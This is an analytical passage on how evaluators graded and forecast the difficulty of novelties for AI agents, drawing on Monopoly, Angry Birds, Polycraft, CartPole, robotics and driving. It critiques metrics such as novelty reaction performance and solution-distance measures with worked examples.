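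The evaluators also graded novelties as easy, medium or hard, but accounts differ on what the grades mean. Doctor and colleagues write that the grades refer to accommodating a novelty, which means performing well despite it. According to *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023), which describes a Monopoly agent, the grades cover both detecting the novelty and using it. A new action in Monopoly was easy if the agent could perform it without preconditions, medium if the agent could discover it by watching other players, and hard if it worked only in specific circumstances, so that the agent might have to explore to learn it. These definitions describe how hard the action is to find, which may have little to do with how many games the agent loses because of it.

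Each trial began with normal games. At some point the evaluators introduced a novelty, which then stayed. The agent had detected it correctly if it reported a novelty after that point and never before. The main measure of performance was

novelty reaction performance = agent's score after the novelty / baseline agent's score before it

The baseline was a strong agent with no special means of handling novelty. If it wins 65% of normal games, an agent that falls from 95% to 80% when the novelty appears scores 123% (80/65), while an agent that wins 60% throughout scores 92% (60/65). The first agent scores higher even though it lost 15 points and the second lost none, so this measure is a poor guide to transfer loss. Measuring that loss requires comparing each agent's own win rates before and after the novelty.

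The average score for a simulated military mission can also hide casualties. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), the agent gets 1 point for destroying the target without friendly casualties, half a point for aborting without casualties, and nothing for failing. Rewarding a safe retreat makes sense where mistakes can kill, but two aborted missions earn the same total as one success and one failure, even though the failure may have involved casualties.

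### Easy, medium and hard in Monopoly

The evaluators assigned the grades when they designed the tests, so the grades can serve as rough forecasts. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report the results of one independent evaluation. Their agent looked one move ahead and estimated the value of the resulting position. Without novelties it won 76.5% of its games against three baseline players, and the next best team's agent won 63.6%. These are the win rates after a novelty, in per cent:

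| Type of novelty | Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class (new kinds of property or action) | Gopalakrishnan and colleagues | 71.1 | 64.9 | 28.9 |
| Class | Best competitor | 58.4 | 61.9 | 43.2 |
| Attribute (changed rents or mortgage rates) | Gopalakrishnan and colleagues | 70.5 | 94.4 | 61.5 |
| Attribute | Best competitor | 62.3 | 68.5 | 46.2 |
| Representation (moved or regrouped properties) | Gopalakrishnan and colleagues | 75.0 | 78.1 | 81.6 |
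| Representation | Best competitor | 58.4 | 50.9 | 67.7 |

The win rate fell from easy to medium to hard in only one of the six rows, as expected if the grades were random. Hard novelties produced the lowest win rate in four rows, so the label "hard" carried some information. The labels "easy" and "medium" did not predict which novelties would lower the win rate more. In the representation tests, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent did better as the grade got harder. The team couldn't work out why, because the evaluators kept the individual novelties secret.

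A later evaluation, which *Methods and Mechanisms* reports, covered more than 60 novelties. The table shows how the agent's win rate changed after a novelty, in percentage points (calculated from the published scores):

| Type of novelty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | +6.7 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Interaction | +4.0 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Relation | −0.4 | −6.8 | −3.2 |

This time the agent did best with the easy novelties, and it did no worse with the hard ones than with the medium ones. However, its win rate *before* the novelty ranged from 79% to 98% across the nine groups, although it was playing ordinary Monopoly in all of them. The novelties can't have caused this spread, which is larger than any change in the table. Whatever did cause it could also explain the apparent advantage of the easy novelties.

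The agent detected every novelty except a fifth of the hard relation novelties. *Methods and Mechanisms* explains that some of these appear only after a particular action, such as completing the expensive green group of properties, which the agent might never do. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result.

The agent's design also affected the outcome. In the team's own tests, adding the software that handles novelties raised the win rate by 7 points for action novelties, 13 for relations and 17 for interactions.

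The grades worked better in a SAIL-ON test with 3D CartPole. When the flying objects began to behave in new ways, one agent's score fell from 0.63 for easy novelties to 0.44 for medium and 0.32 for hard. But novelties in relations and interactions barely affected the agent, which scored between 0.85 and 0.90 at every grade. The grades ranked the changes correctly within one type, but didn't show which types would lower the agent's score.

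### Do higher levels do more damage?

Class novelties were the hardest type for the Monopoly agents. They came first in the early list of novelties, so they should have been the easiest if that list ranked novelties by difficulty. The agent by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues won an average of 55% of its games after a class novelty, compared with 75% after an attribute novelty and 78% after a representation novelty. Class novelties were also the worst type for the best competitor.

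An agent that made pogo sticks in Polycraft World was tested on all eight levels of the final hierarchy. Its novelty reaction performance was 96% for objects, the first level, and 51% for events, the last, but it did not fall steadily in between. It was 63% for agents, 44% for the environment and 99% for goals. The rank correlation between level and damage to performance is about 0.33, and a random ordering of the eight levels would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in five.

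*NovPhy* (2023) separates the level from the task more carefully. It applies one novelty from each level to five kinds of physical problem in Angry Birds, a game in which players fire birds at pigs with a slingshot. The 47 people tested noticed nearly all the novelties and passed more than 80% of the later tasks in most of the 40 combinations of novelty and problem. They did worse where the solution required a very accurate shot. They were least likely to notice a stronger upward air current in a problem where it required only a slight change of aim. How accurate the shot had to be and how visible the change was seem to explain these results better than the level does, though the researchers reached this explanation after the experiment.

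The order of the levels isn't fixed. *NovPhy* puts interactions fourth and relations fifth, and the final hierarchy reverses them. The hierarchy is probably best used as a checklist, so that evaluators don't test only one kind of surprise.

Holder and colleagues similarly conclude from the programme as a whole that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, and that difficulty depends heavily on the agent. They still think it would be interesting to look for domain characteristics that make adaptation harder. Holder also co-wrote the framework by Doctor and colleagues, so is not opposed to complexity measures. Another lesson from the programme was that an agent can perform well without detecting the novelty, for example because its method never relied on the detail that changed.

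### How hard a novelty is to notice

An agent that doesn't notice a change may keep following a plan that no longer works. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (Pinto, Xue and colleagues, 2021) calculates how hard it would be to notice objects in Angry Birds that look normal but behave differently, such as unusually bouncy wood.

Their method first lists the objects a bird can hit. For each one, it uses simple rules of physics to work out which other objects would move, and whether the movement would reveal the novelty. Changed friction, for instance, shows when a block slides but not when it falls. The method then calculates two scores:

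1. The first is based on the share of possible targets that would *not* reveal the novelty. If no target would reveal it, that shot counts as 1, and the method simulates a shot at the most informative target and repeats the calculation. It stops at the first shot where some target would reveal the novelty, adds up the shares and divides by the number of birds.
2. The second is the number of wasted shots for a player who always picks the most informative target, divided by the number of birds.

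The difficulty is the average of the two scores. Suppose a player has three birds and can hit eight objects, two of which would reveal the novelty. The first score is 0.75/3 = 0.25. If the most informative target is one of those two, the second score is 0, and the difficulty is about 0.13. In another level, no target reveals the novelty on the first shot, but one of four does on the second. The first score is (1 + 0.75)/3 = 0.58. If the most informative target reveals the novelty on the second shot, the second score is 1/3, and the difficulty is 0.46.

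Pinto and colleagues generated 100 levels for each of three novelties: pigs that fell more slowly, wood that was four times as bouncy, and stone that was five times as durable. They labeled the easiest third of each set easy, the next third medium and the rest hard. Then they asked 20 people to play 15 of the levels once each and report any novelty.

The researchers calculated the difficulty before anyone played, so this was a real forecast. For all three novelties, the share of people who noticed the change fell from easy to medium to hard levels, as predicted. Everyone noticed the slow pigs in the easy levels, and nobody did in the hard ones. A random guess would get all three orders right one time in 216. The number of shots people needed also matched the forecast, except that they needed fewer for durable stone in the medium levels than in the easy ones.

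However, the sample was small. The fifteen levels were divided among nine combinations of novelty and grade, leaving one or two for each, so a single unusual level could have a large effect. Pinto and colleagues tested no AI agents because none for this task were publicly available. The calculation also requires complete knowledge of the novelty, including which objects have changed and how. This suits an evaluator who wants a fair test, but a developer preparing for unknown novelties doesn't have that information.

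### Twelve forecasts for agents

Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, tried to predict how much a novelty would hurt AI agents in a clone of Angry Birds. Their measure compares the action sequences that solve a level before and after the change. For solutions of the same length, it is in essence

distance = (solutions before − solutions after + total shift) / larger number of solutions

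The shift is how far the actions in a solution are from those in the nearest solution to the other version, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a novelty cuts the number of solutions from 50 to 30, and the 30 matched pairs differ by 0.1 each. The distance is (20 + 3)/50 = 0.46. If a novelty instead raises the number from 30 to 50, the distance is (−20 + 3)/50 = −0.34. A negative value therefore means that the game has probably become easier. (The printed formula divides by the larger number twice. That would usually make the values much smaller than the published ones, so it may be a slip.)

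To find solutions, Nikonova and colleagues let 50 random agents play 100 levels with and without each of 12 novelties. They graded a novelty as easy if its distance was 0 or less, medium if it was up to 0.3, and hard above that. Only then did they run agents designed to handle novelty, on more than 1,000 levels per novelty. The changes in the agents' average pass rate, in percentage points, were:

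| Forecast | Distance | Change for each novelty | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.16 to −0.03 | −5, +20, −13, −7 | −1.3 |
| Medium | 0.22 to 0.29 | −19, −2, −7, −17, −9 | −10.8 |
| Hard | 0.43 to 0.76 | −10, −13, −35 | −19.3 |

The averages are in the predicted order, and across the 12 novelties a larger distance was associated with a larger drop in pass rate (a correlation of about 0.70, calculated from the published figures). But the correlation depends mostly on two novelties, one that lowered the pass rate by 35 points and one that raised it by 20. Without them, it falls to about 0.26. Nikonova and colleagues count two novelties as misclassified, one easy and one medium, and suggest that more random agents or levels would correct this.

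The forecasts were grades rather than points, so their error can't be measured directly. A straight line fitted to the distances misses the actual change by 7.7 points on average. Always predicting the average change would miss by 8.1 points, so the distance adds very little, even though the line was fitted to the same 12 results it was tested on. The measure did identify the worst novelty, which may be the most useful thing for an evaluator to know.

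The random agents have to play levels that contain the novelty, so the distance is most useful to someone grading tests before any agent exists.

### Robots

In robotics, environmental complexity has served mainly to describe what a robot has achieved. The ALFUS framework (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed with other agencies, rates autonomy on three axes: the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment, and the robot's independence from human operators. A robot that crosses an empty field by itself and one that crosses a forest by itself are equally independent, but the second gets a higher rating for its environment. This makes it harder to advertise a level of autonomy that a robot reaches only in simple environments. But a developer can't use the ratings to predict how much performance the first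 robot would lose in the forest.

Jacob Crandall and Michael Goodrich came closer to a forecast in the early 2000s. They described a remotely operated robot's performance as a function of "world complexity" and of how long its operator had been neglecting it. To use invented figures, suppose a robot works acceptably without attention for 30 seconds in an open hall but only 10 seconds in a cluttered one, and its operator needs 10 seconds to put it back on course. The operator can then manage four robots in the open hall (30/10 + 1) but only two in the cluttered one (10/10 + 1). A complexity measure could therefore help decide how many robots to assign to each operator. Each robot's performance curves have to come from trials, so a forecast is most reliable for places that resemble the trial sites.

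Many robotics researchers now try to predict real performance from a simulator. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested the same navigation agents in a real laboratory and in a virtual copy of it. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, partly because the simulator let agents slide along walls, which the real robot couldn't do. After the researchers adjusted the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.84. They chose those settings using the real results, so the simulator might predict performance less accurately in an unfamiliar building.

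A correlation also doesn't show how much real performance a developer would lose by choosing the wrong policy. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) therefore also uses the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, this metric takes the largest gap in real performance between that policy and any other that the simulator puts in the wrong order with it, then averages these gaps over all policies. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time in reality, and 70%, 40% and 50% in the simulator. The simulator reverses the last two, which differ by 5 points in reality, so the violation is (0 + 5 + 5)/3 = 3.3 points. A developer who only wants the best policy would lose nothing here, because the simulator still ranks it first.

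These simulator tests compare agents within one setting, so they can show that policy A will beat policy B on a real robot, but not that a warehouse will be harder than a kitchen.

### Road vehicles

Doctor and colleagues illustrate domain complexity with driving. They consider it intuitive that a long rural road is less complex than a busy city at night, with its pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights. Turning this intuition into a number requires a rule for how much each road user adds to the complexity.

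One approach borrows the form of the law of gravity. Each nearby road user gets a weight, which may depend on its size or speed. Each weight is divided by the square of that road user's distance, and the score is the sum of the results. Suppose a lorry with a weight of 4 is 20 metres away and a cyclist with a weight of 1 is 5 metres away. The lorry contributes 4/20² = 0.01 and the cyclist 1/5² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If the cyclist moves to 10 metres away, the cyclist's contribution falls to 0.01 and the total to 0.02.

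Such a score can rank moments in a recorded drive, which helps engineers choose scenes for testing. It is less convincing as a forecast of how hard a whole city will be. A queue of stationary cars scores high because the cars are close together, although waiting in it is easy. A lone traffic officer whose hand signals contradict the lights scores low, yet could confuse a system that has never encountered one. The weights could also come from accident data or ratings by human drivers, but these sources reflect what is hard for people, which may not be hard for software.

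None of the complexity measures described so far has been tested against the failures of cars in service or a driving system's performance in a new city. A company expanding to new cities could run such a test. It would calculate complexity scores from recorded traffic, publish a forecast of how often its cars will need human help in each new city, and compare the forecast with the actual rate in the first months of service. It would need to count collisions separately, because cars that stop and ask for help more often may also be safer.
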